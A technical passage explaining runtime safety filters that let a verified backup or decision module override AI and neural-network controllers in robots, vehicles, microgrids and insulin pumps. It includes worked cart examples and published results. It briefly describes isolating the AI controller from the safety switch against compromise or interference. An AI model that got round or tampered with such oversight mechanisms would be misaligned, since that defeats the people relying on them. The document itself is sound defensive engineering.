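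This is close to the ideal case for Simplex, because the only limit is the ground and the backup is a single short manoeuvre that engineers can study exhaustively. One rescue shows that the mechanism works in service, but not how often it would fail. Commercial aviation sets the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the switch does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Still, the idea has spread well beyond aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

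### Finding the recoverable set

For a cart that brakes in front of a wall, a one-line formula describes the recoverable set. For most other plants, engineers start from a Lyapunov function V, which works like stored energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls while the backup is in control. Since V can only fall, the plant can't leave the set of states where V ≤ c. If the plant and the backup are both linear, V can be a quadratic formula xᵀPx, and engineers find the matrix P by solving a linear equation. The set V ≤ c is then an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if the state has more than two numbers.

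Suppose a cart has to stay between two walls, each 1 m from the centre of the gap. Let x be its position in metres from the centre and v its velocity in m/s, and let the backup apply an acceleration of −x − v, which pulls the cart back to the centre. Under this backup, the function V = 1.5x² + xv + v² falls at a rate of x² + v², so a cart that starts inside an ellipse of constant V stays inside it. The largest such ellipse that fits between the walls is V ≤ 1.25. But the cart can only accelerate at 1 m/s², and near the edge of that ellipse the backup would require up to 1.22 m/s², so the ellipse has to shrink to V ≤ 0.83. The smaller ellipse allows a speed of at most 0.91 m/s at the centre, although full braking could stop the cart in time from 1.41 m/s.

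That loss is typical. An ellipsoid takes very little computation to test but is usually much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the switch takes control away from the AI earlier than necessary. Choosing a better backup helps. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) computes the ellipsoid and the backup's control law together in one convex optimisation, which also allows for bounded disturbances and input limits.

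Reachability analysis can recover more of the safe states that the ellipsoid leaves out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses the ellipsoid only as a target. Its program computes every state the plant could reach from a box of starting states under the backup controller. It accepts the box if all the resulting trajectories stay within the safety limits and end inside the ellipsoid. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and tries again. The calculation took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop, but it is done before deployment. At runtime, the decision module only has to look up whether the plant's state is in an accepted box.

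### Switching one period early

The decision module acts once per control period, so it must switch while the backup can still cope with whatever the AI controller does in the next period. Phan and colleagues list three ways to ensure this, one of which is to shrink the recoverable set by the largest change any action could cause in one period. The cart's inequality does this by assuming full acceleration, which is why the cart needs 0.71 m at 1 m/s.

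The decision module can also simulate the action that the AI controller proposes. If the proposal is to hold the speed at 1 m/s, the cart covers 0.1 m and then needs 0.5 m to stop, so 0.60 m is enough. This simulation starts from the latest measurements and has a prediction horizon of one period, so it is about the smallest digital twin possible. If disturbances matter, the module has to compute a reachable set for that period instead of a single trajectory.

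In a warehouse with many carts, each cart's safety also depends on what the others do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every vehicle its own switch and splits each no-collision condition into two halves, one per vehicle. If both vehicles meet their halves, they can't collide, and they don't have to negotiate. The switching rule allows for the worst action by every neighbour, so it will trigger often on a crowded floor.

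A reachable set is expensive to compute every few milliseconds. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, found the recoverable set with a barrier certificate but still computed a reachable set in each period to decide when to switch. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, removed that step. Their certificate h is positive in the recoverable states they can certify, the opposite sign to the function B used for the cart. From the current state and the proposed action, the decision module predicts the value of h one period η ahead with a Taylor series:

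h + ηh′ + η²h″/2 + …

The engineers calculate in advance the largest error, λ, that cutting the series short can cause. The module switches to the backup controller if the predicted value minus λ is zero or less. It also switches if any state variable is close enough to a limit of its permitted range to cross it within one period, because λ is valid only inside that range. The module only has to evaluate a polynomial to make these checks.

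The proof has a small gap because it treats the predicted value at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, when h could drop below zero and recover before the period ends. This is unlikely to matter at the 3.2 ms period that Damare and colleagues used, and checking the polynomial's minimum over the period would close the gap.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network had to keep the voltage from the solar panels' inverter within 3% of 480 V. The backup was a droop controller, a standard device in power systems. To find out how early the method switches to the backup, they replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the switch came after 127.4 periods, less than 10 ms before the voltage would otherwise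 have crossed the limit, at 130.2 periods.

The trained network never triggered the switch in ordinary runs. With only the solar panels connected, it settled the voltage in 68 ms, compared with 102 ms for the backup. Damare and colleagues then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's input that would mislead it. They found 19 such cases across three versions of the microgrid. All 19 broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone, and none did with the switch in place.

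The proof assumes that the equations are exact and contain no noise. Their predicted voltages differed from those in the more detailed simulator by up to 0.21%, while the switch acted on average 0.46% below the limit. This margin was large enough, but the proof did not guarantee that it would be.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the AI controller stays off after a switch until a person turns it back on. That is acceptable for testing new software, but a facility could lose hours of good operation after one bad proposal at night. Phan and colleagues let the decision module return control automatically. Under one of their rules, the module simulates the AI controller for several steps and returns control if it would not trigger the switch again. Under the other, the module waits until the plant is well clear of the switching boundary.

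The simulated rover uses the second rule. It drives at up to 0.8 m/s among fixed obstacles and brakes at up to 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the backup takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away after the next step. The AI controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps. The distance between the two thresholds affects how often control switches, but not safety, because the forward test keeps running.

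The Neural Simplex design retrains the AI controller while the backup is in control, so that the AI controller is less likely to repeat its mistake when it takes over again. During this time, the AI controller keeps proposing actions that the plant doesn't carry out. A model predicts the result of each action, and the training program gives unrecoverable ones a large penalty. In 10,000 runs with a rover, control switched to the backup 456 times, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the old and new networks from the same 1,000 starting positions, without switching to the backup. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations in which the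 network fails.

The penalty proved essential in a separate experiment with a balancing pole. Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the backup's action in place of each unrecoverable action they proposed. All 1,000 test runs of these networks ended in an unrecoverable action, while networks trained with penalties for their own mistakes produced none. An operator who trains an AI controller behind a filter should therefore include the rejected proposals in the training data.

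### Backups that nobody has verified

All of these designs need a backup controller that has been proved safe. If the plant and its limits are linear, standard software can compute one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct method for nonlinear plants. Its design allows the backup to be another neural network, even one that makes mistakes.

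The decision module always stores a plan, which is a list of commands it has already checked. Following the plan and then repeating its last command keeps the plant safe forever. In each cycle, the AI controller proposes an action, and the backup works out a complete plan that begins with it. For the cart, that could be "accelerate as proposed, then brake and stay put". The decision module simulates the new plan. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the plant carries out the proposed action. If it is unsafe or arrives late, the plant carries out the next command of the old plan.

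Safety follows by induction. The plant starts with a safe plan, and each cycle either replaces it with another safe plan or uses up one of its commands, which leaves the rest safe. This holds for any AI controller and any backup. A poor backup only makes the decision module reject more of the AI controller's proposals.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle up to 90,000 feet across. The main controller steers each aircraft straight for the far side, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup is a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which its designers had mainly analysed for two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.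 With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they forced detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,600 feet apart on much straighter paths. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

That last half foot of slack is meaningful only because the decision module simulated the aircraft with the same equations that moved them. With noisy sensors or gusts of wind, the module has to compute reachable sets while the plant runs. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about 2 ms, but not for the aircraft. Unlike a feedback controller, a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't respond to new measurements, so the range of places where the plant might be grows with every step.

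### How much to prove in advance

Engineers disagree about how much of the safety system needs a proof before it runs. Sha's original design and those of Damare, Jäger and their colleagues establish the backup's recoverable set beforehand, so the runtime test is quick. Black-Box Simplex requires a proof only for the decision module.

Jäger and colleagues object that a small embedded computer may not finish such extensive checks in time. Mehmood and colleagues answer the safety concern well, because the stored plan takes over if a check is late. But a plant whose checks are often late will spend much of its time carrying out backup plans, and the owner will get little benefit from the AI controller.

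Both designs still require some offline proof. They need a correct decision module, an accurate model and a safe starting state. Black-Box Simplex also needs an argument that its plans end in a safe state. For the F-16s, a plan counts as safe only if it ends with the wings nearly level and every pair of aircraft moving apart for several seconds. A person had to work out that such aircraft won't meet again if they keep flying straight. Someone also had to supply the first plan, in which all the aircraft circle clockwise.

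The choice between an advance proof and runtime simulation should probably depend on the system being controlled. Proving a cart's backup controller safe takes a few lines, so there is no reason to replace that proof with a simulation in every cycle. For a system with 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, checking one plan at a time is far more realistic than proving safety for every state.

### Keeping the AI away from the switch

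Every version of Simplex assumes that the decision module runs on time and that the AI controller can't interfere with it. These assumptions can easily fail when the module and the controller share a computer, because neural networks usually run on large software packages that vary a lot in response time and that attackers can compromise in many ways.

Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor, a program that divides one chip into separate virtual machines. One machine runs Linux and the AI controller, while the other handles the safety-critical sensors, the motors, the decision module and the backup. The AI controller can't access the motors directly, so it leaves its proposed action in a shared mailbox. In the pendulum version, the decision module checks whether the message is recent, so it switches to the backup if the network freezes as well as when the system is in a dangerous state.

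They built this for a balancing pendulum and for a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The pendulum's decision module computes xᵀPx, which reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When a hard push drove the pendulum's state outside the ellipsoid, the backup took over and returned control once the value had fallen below 0.1. As obstacles get closer, the rover's backup limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 ms. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the network requested. The backup's limits still applied, and the rover finished its course down the corridor.

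However, neither system has a full safety proof. The pendulum's decision module tests the current state but doesn't predict the next one, so a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the backup takes over. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction, but they left it out because timing was tight and the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate. They never saw a failure. Since computing xᵀPx takes less than half a microsecond in a control period of 4 ms, a one-step prediction would probably have fitted in the time available. The rover's distance thresholds come from experiments, because its wheels slid on the corridor floor.

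### Several backups on one robot

A backup that can recover from more states may be slower. Jäger and colleagues therefore let the decision module choose between several verified backups. The module allows an action if at least one backup could recover from the resulting state. During a recovery, it can also switch to a faster backup once the plant reaches a state that backup can handle.

The example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Both backups use the same path-following rule, one with a desired speed of 1 m/s and the other 1.5 m/s. Each backup's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so the program computed a separate set of safe states for each range of curvature. At runtime the decision module uses only the sets for upcoming bends. In simulation with the same equations as the proof, the robot stayed within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, although the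 main controller steered the wrong way for three seconds in each. Having both backups available added a good deal of complexity but only modestly increased how far the robot could drift before the switch, to 0.44 m on average, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the backups separately.

The same one-step prediction failed on the real robot, which strayed up to 11.4 m from its path when faults were injected. The equations left out wheel slip, slow actuators and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, which triggers the switch earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.5 s, each backup alone kept the robot within 0.94 m of its path, but the robot exceeded the limit three times with the backups combined. It took a look-ahead of 0.75 s to keep the robot within the limit in every configuration.

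A neural network that had learned from a human driver then steered the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path and needed about one short intervention per run. These results are encouraging, but the look-ahead came from trial and error, so the real robot's safety depended on a tested margin and no longer on the theorem.

### When the backup has no safe action

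Some plants have no equivalent of braking. Phan and colleagues also applied their design to a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. No action can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the backup can only turn the pump off. A state therefore counts as recoverable if the patient's blood sugar won't fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Retraining worked well here too, with the switch acting in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

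The healthy range in the study also has an upper limit, 11 mmol/L, which the recoverability test ignores. Without insulin, the patient's blood sugar can rise above that limit, and this backup cannot bring it down. The guarantee covers low blood sugar, which is the more urgent danger, and leaves high blood sugar, which develops more slowly, to the AI controller or a doctor. An aeroplane that circles as its backup has a similar problem, because circling is safe only until the fuel runs low. For such plants, the backup has to hand over to something else in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, observe that existing methods for designing backups don't account for a deadline for correcting the plant's course.

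If the backup can't keep the plant safe even from the plant's normal operating state, that state lies outside the recoverable set, and the decision module never lets the AI controller act. The engineers will therefore find out early, and they can add clearance, lower the speed limit or design another backup.

A backup that works in the model but not on the plant is much more dangerous, because the problem can stay hidden until the backup has to act. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, warns that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work after a physical failure, which can change how the plant behaves. Suppose the cart's brakes have weakened from 1 to 0.8 m/s² and the decision module still uses the old value. When the cart is moving at 1 m/s and is 0.71 m from the wall, the module lets the AI controller accelerate. One cycle later the cart is 0.605 m from the wall at 1.1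 m/s and needs 0.756 m to stop. The decision module switches to the backup as designed, but even at full braking the cart hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. A digital twin that had detected the weaker brakes from earlier stops would have raised the switching threshold at 1 m/s to 0.86 m, and the cart would have stopped in time.

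## Simulating each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre

Besides moving a switching threshold, a digital twin that has detected the cart's weakening brakes can simulate each proposed action before the cart carries it out, then simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state where that action leaves the cart. If the simulated cart ends up safely parked, the safety filter allows the action. Nobody has to compute the recoverable set beforehand, because each simulation shows whether one particular state belongs to it.

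### The test and the induction behind it

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the simplest version. In every cycle the filter does the following:

1. Read the plant's current state.
2. Simulate the AI controller's proposed action for one cycle.
3. Simulate the backup controller from the resulting state, for at most N cycles.
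4. Accept the action if the simulated plant reaches the terminal set without leaving the safe set on the way. Otherwise, let the backup controller act for this cycle.

The simulated trajectory has to end in the terminal set, which is invariant, so that the system stays safe after the simulation ends. For the cart, this set contains the states in which it is parked. When the cart is 0.65 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, for example, the filter lets it hold its speed for another cycle, because the simulated cart then brakes to a stop 5 cm from the wall.

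The proof uses the induction behind Black-Box Simplex to show that the last accepted backup plan is always still available. The plant starts inside the terminal set. If the filter accepts an action, the twin has just simulated a safe backup manoeuvre from the state that action leads to. If the filter rejects an action or the simulation takes too long, the backup carries out the next cycle of the manoeuvre that last passed the test. Bastani's backup, though, is a feedback rule rather than a stored list of commands, so it can correct small deviations.

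### Where the manoeuvre can end

Unlike a parked cart, a pole balanced on a moving cart falls over at the slightest touch, so Bastani builds the backup from two controllers. A recovery controller steers the plant towards a resting point, and a simple linear controller holds it there. Engineers have to find a region around the resting point, called the terminal set, and prove in advance that the linear controller works there. They can do both with sum-of-squares programming. The recovery controller needs no proof and can be another neural network, because the simulation exposes its failures before they affect the plant.

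Bastani tested this on a simulated pole that had to stay within 0.15 radians of upright while the cart moved to the right. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the AI controller was safe without any filter, and adding one only reduced the distance the cart covered. In runs of 1,000 steps, the AI controller spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the filtered version never left the safe set. A third version, with the linear controller but no recovery controller, was also safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around a resting point.

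The system can still be moving in the terminal set. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, consider a drone that traces the edge of a spreading wildfire. The fire may reach a hovering drone, so their backup flies directly away from the fire. The terminal set consists of the states in which the drone is far enough away and leaving fast enough, and it moves outwards with the fire. This works only if the drone can fly faster than the fire can spread and an upper limit on the fire's speed is known. Agrawal and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs a backup controller and a terminal set, because some systems have neither.

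### Searching for a later switch

Suppose the cart's track crosses a 1 m wide aisle that carts may cross but not stop in. The terminal set now contains only states where the cart is parked outside the aisle. At speeds up to 1 m/s, one more cycle of driving moves the cart's stopping point forward by at most 0.21 m. The stopping point can't cross the aisle in one cycle, so model predictive shielding halts the cart at the edge and keeps it there.

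The crossing may still be safe. If the cart is 0.6 m from the aisle at 1 m/s, drives on for 1.2 s and then brakes, it stops 10 cm beyond the far side. The shielding filter never tests this manoeuvre because it always simulates switching to the backup after one cycle.

Kim and colleagues compare three filters, including shielding, using the same notation. Δt is the length of a cycle, T_S is the time for which the simulated AI controller stays in charge, and T_B is the time that the backup then has. A candidate trajectory follows the AI controller for T_S and then the backup for T_B. It is valid if it stays in the safe set throughout and ends in the terminal set. Shielding tests only T_S = Δt. The gatekeeper algorithm chooses the largest T_S, up to a limit T_H, that gives a valid trajectory. In practice, it starts with T_H and works down a list of values until a candidate passes. The British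 research agency ARIA uses the word "gatekeeper" for something else.

Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. If shielding accepts an action, the candidate with T_S = Δt is valid. Gatekeeper can choose Δt as its switching time, so it also finds a valid candidate and lets the AI controller act. The converse is false, as the aisle example shows. The theorem compares the two filters in the same state and requires T_H to be at least Δt. With a short T_H or a coarse list of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like shielding.

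The chosen candidate becomes the committed trajectory. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) proves safety by considering two cases. If a later check finds a valid candidate, that candidate replaces the committed trajectory. Otherwise, the plant continues along the old one, which was already safe for all future time. The program that generates backup trajectories can produce unsafe ones without undermining the proof, because the validity test rejects them. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) drops the rule of choosing the candidate with the latest switch and lets engineers select among valid candidates by any criterion, such as energy use.

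A late switch is harder to simulate, though. Braking just after the cart enters the aisle would leave it standing there, so its safety depends on finishing the crossing. With shielding, the twin has to predict the effect of a single proposed action, while with gatekeeper it also has to predict what the AI controller will do for the next second or more. That is easy if the controller is a fixed network that reads distance and speed, and hard if it reads camera images, which the twin would then have to generate. Agrawal and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the committed trajectory to a separate tracking controller, so the planner that proposed it can't change it halfway across.

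Agrawal and colleagues also assume that new measurements of the surroundings can add to the states the filter classifies as safe at a given time but can never remove any. If a person may walk to the spot where the cart is due to stop, the filter must therefore classify that spot as unsafe from the start.

### Changing the action instead of refusing it

Shielding and gatekeeper either accept what the AI controller wants or hand over to something else. A control barrier function allows a gentler response, in which the filter picks the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, define such a function h by three conditions:

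- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- From every state with h(x) ≥ 0, at least one allowed action gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a constant times h. h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. The barrier certificates used in advance proofs describe a plant under one particular controller, whereas a control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists, which the filter must then find.

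With its sign reversed, the cart's barrier certificate from the advance proof becomes h = d − v²/(2b), the gap that would remain after full braking. With b = 1 m/s² and an acceleration u towards the wall, dh/dt = −v(1 + u). If the engineers choose α(h) = 5h, the third condition becomes u ≤ 5h/v − 1. At 1 m/s, the filter permits any acceleration when the gap is at least 0.9 m. At a gap of 0.7 m the cart may not speed up, at 0.6 m it has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder, and at 0.5 m it has to brake fully. This filter slows the cart gradually, whereas the shielding filter would not intervene until the last moment and would then brake hard.

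When the action consists of several numbers, the filter finds the closest acceptable one by solving a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The expression ‖u − u_AI‖ is the distance between the chosen action and the proposed one. For plants whose equations are linear in the action, the condition is linear in u, and standard software solves such problems in milliseconds.

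Few plants have a formula for h as simple as the cart's, so Chen and colleagues compute h by simulation. The program simulates the backup from the current state for a fixed time. It records the plant's margin to its safety limits at each moment and its margin inside the terminal set at the end. The smallest of these margins is h, so h is at least zero exactly when the backup works. For a cart with full braking as its backup, this gives the formula above.

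The program also computes how far each later point of the simulated trajectory would shift if the present state shifted slightly. The filter uses this to calculate how a change in the action would affect every margin, and it imposes the barrier condition on all of them at once. In practice it checks only a finite list of moments, so the engineers have to bound the error between them.

The quadratic program always has a solution, because the backup's own action satisfies every condition. If the plant follows the backup now, it moves along the trajectory the program has already simulated. The predicted margins at given future times don't change, so their rates of change are zero. Each rate must be at least −α(margin), and zero meets this requirement whenever the margin isn't negative. The condition at the end of the trajectory holds because the backup keeps the plant in the terminal set. The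 backup may never have to act, and Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), who demonstrated a related filter on two quadrotors, treat it as a certificate that the plant can still be kept safe.

The AI controller's freedom under this method depends heavily on the backup manoeuvre. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues first used a backup that steered the car back to the lane centre at a set speed, which made the set of permitted states clearly smaller than the largest possible set. When they made the backup steer harder and slow the car to a standstill, the two sets were almost identical. The method also scales well. For a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, each cycle took about 33 ms, most of it spent solving the quadratic program. Computing the largest possible set directly becomes impractical beyond four or five state variables.

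### A corridor and a highway

Kim and colleagues simulated all three filters on two tasks. In the first, a robot has to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through. The obstacle moves at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and then starts again from the left. The only shelter is a pocket in the side wall. The backup drives the robot into the pocket and keeps it there. The terminal set consists of the pocket and the goal, and gatekeeper searches up to 10 s ahead for a switching time.

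In the second task, a car described by eight state variables drives on a five-lane highway at 10 m/s. The backup manoeuvre is a change to a designated lane. The table gives the share of time for which each filter left the original controller's action unchanged, averaged over five trials with random starting conditions.

| Filter | Corridor: original controller kept | Corridor: goal reached | Corridor: computing time | Highway: original controller kept | Highway: goal reached | Highway: computing time |
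|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper, one candidate at a time | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, candidates in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | Yes | 2.97 ms |

The filters had to return a result every 100 ms in the corridor and every 50 ms on the highway. On average, all of them finished early, but safety depends on meeting the deadline in every cycle.

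The robot in the corridor had the same problem as the cart at the aisle. Shielding and the barrier function sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper let it hide in the pocket while the obstacle first passed, then leave once the simulation showed that a later switch to the backup manoeuvre would still work.

Gatekeeper's advantage in the corridor is large and has a clear cause, so five trials are probably enough to establish it, but they are far too few to estimate how often a filter would fail. The controllers tested were also conventional, a simple feedback rule in the corridor and an optimisation-based path follower on the highway. A learned controller that makes erratic proposals might not keep 87.5% of its actions.

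### Judging an action by its backup

All three filters tend to refuse harmless actions because they check whether a backup remains available rather than whether carrying on would be safe. Kim and colleagues call this check "safety evaluation on backup".

In the highway example, the car's own lane is clear, and the backup manoeuvre is a change to an empty lane farther over, with another vehicle moving in the lane between. Driving straight on is safe the whole time, yet shielding and the barrier function start changing lanes because the backup manoeuvre might otherwise become unavailable. Gatekeeper finds that the car can go straight for another 6 s and still change lanes afterwards, so it doesn't intervene.

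The backup manoeuvre is partly to blame. Slowing down in a clear lane would have been a more natural choice, and the three filters might then have differed much less. When a filter intervenes too often, engineers should probably try to improve the backup before looking for a different filter.

But some of this caution is unavoidable. Knowing that the AI controller can safely carry on indefinitely would require a proof about it, which the filter is meant to make unnecessary. A simulation of the controller covers only a limited period, so unless it ends in the terminal set, as it does when the robot reaches its goal, only the backup can guarantee safety afterwards. Gatekeeper is less strict about when the backup must work, requiring only that it work from some point within T_H instead of after the next cycle. If no such point exists, Gatekeeper also rejects the proposed action. A longer T_H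 makes rejection less likely but takes more computing time and requires the twin to predict accurately further ahead.

### One simulated trajectory is not enough

Everything so far assumes that the plant does exactly what the twin predicts. Suppose the cart is 0.605 m from the wall at 1 m/s and the AI controller proposes to hold its speed. The simulated cart stops with 5 mm to spare, so the filter accepts the action. If the real brakes are 2% weaker than the twin's, the real cart hits the wall. Simulating a single trajectory doesn't prove that the neighbouring trajectories a gust, a worn brake or a sensor error would produce are also safe.

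In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) added random disturbances of at most 0.01 per step to the speeds in simulations of a balancing pole and two kinds of vehicle among obstacles. Ordinary shielding, which ignores such disturbances, was only slightly safer than the AI controller with no filter.

According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), engineers can allow for such model errors either by treating them as a disturbance with a known limit or by describing them with probabilities.

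If the real system's deviation from its simulated position has a known limit, the filter can still simulate a single trajectory and keep at least that far from danger. For a cart that always stays within 5 cm of its simulated position, the filter can require 5 cm of clearance everywhere. Agrawal and colleagues do this for bounded disturbances and measurement errors, using a tracking controller to keep the deviation small. They warn that careless safety margins can leave a robot stuck, unable to find any plan that passes.

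The filter can also check a set of states instead of a single trajectory. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), the backup is a tube, a region that moves over time. The backup controller keeps the plant inside the tube under any disturbance within given limits, and the filter checks that the whole tube lies in the safe set. Llanes and colleagues compute reachable sets in each cycle for the same purpose.

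*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the barrier method to handle errors in the estimated state. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends it to handle unknown parameters by including a running estimate of them in the filter's conditions. For the cart, one such parameter could be the strength of the brakes.

A generous safety margin does not help if the simulation leaves out the hazard. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, simulated a four-legged robot walking past loose ceiling fixtures, unstable stacks and falling dominoes. A filter that tested the braking manoeuvre against the objects' present positions kept the robot free of collisions in 43.3% of 150 episodes. When a vision-language model predicted where the objects would fall, and the filter tested the same manoeuvre against those predictions, the figure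 rose to 99.3%. A robot that stopped and never reached its goal still counted as safe. An added statistical margin for prediction errors made a difference of only one episode, so the improvement came almost entirely from including the motion of the surroundings in the twin.

When the disturbance has no firm limit, the filter can simulate the backup manoeuvre many times with random disturbances and draw a box around the resulting states at each step, as Li and Bastani do. It accepts an action only if all the boxes lie in the safe set and the last one also lies in the terminal set. With this change, all their test runs were safe, but the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20% in the hardest of the three systems.

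The guarantee behind those results is much weaker than the results. For a plant with four state numbers, Li and Bastani's formula requires about 600,000 simulations before the box at each step contains 99% of outcomes with 99% confidence. They used 1,500, for which the formula gives only about 84%. They also computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, because recomputing them in each cycle would have taken too long. They acknowledge that this shortcut breaks the guarantee.

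*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the plant's equations from data, along with a measure of how uncertain they are. It then accepts states from which the backup succeeds with high probability. Here too, the check requires a lot of computation, and it takes up most of the training time if the filter runs at every step.

The risk of failure also grows over a plant's working life. Li and Bastani point out that their guarantee doesn't extend to an unlimited run, because each step brings another chance of an unusually large disturbance. If a cart's filter checks ten actions a second and each check carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of a crash, the cart will crash on average about once every 28 hours of driving.

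## Correcting proposed actions by online optimisation

A filter that simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre can only check whether that manoeuvre still works. A predictive safety filter, also called a model-predictive safety filter, uses the twin to search all possible manoeuvres for a safe one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.

Suppose the cart is 0.6 m from the wall at 1 m/s, the filter checks every 0.1 s, and the AI controller proposes full acceleration. Model predictive shielding rejects this action and brakes fully. The control barrier function with α(h) = 5h brakes at 0.5 m/s². The predictive safety filter calculates that the cart can hold its speed for one more cycle and still stop in time, so it changes the acceleration from 1 m/s² to zero.

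### The optimisation problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), control engineers at ETH Zurich, describe the method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. In every cycle, the filter plans n actions ahead by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u_AI − u₀‖ over u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁

subject to these conditions:

- x₀ is the state that the sensors have just measured.
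- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), so each predicted state follows from the one before it according to the model.
- Each state xᵢ lies in the safe set, minus a margin that grows with i.
- Each action uᵢ is within the plant's physical limits, minus a similar margin.
- The last state, xₙ, lies in the terminal set.

The plant carries out only u₀. In the next cycle, the filter solves the problem again from a new measurement. If the proposed action can begin a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the plant gets the nearest action that can begin a valid plan.

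The filter uses model predictive control to find the plan that interferes least with the AI controller's proposed actions, rather than the plan that runs the plant best. Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that this problem is generally easier than that of an ordinary predictive controller, because the filter only has to keep the plant safe while the AI controller handles comfort and cost.

Distance is a sensible measure of closeness if the AI controller proposes a single action. Some learned controllers instead output a probability distribution with several peaks, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) replaces the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The filter still solves one optimisation problem per cycle, and the paper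 proves an upper bound on how much the filtering reduces performance.

### Why there is always a plan

The filter would be of little use if it could steer the plant into a state from which no valid plan exists. Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the optimisation problem has a solution now, it will have one in every later cycle. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) goes through the standard proof, which assumes that the model is exact and that the terminal set is invariant under a known terminal controller.

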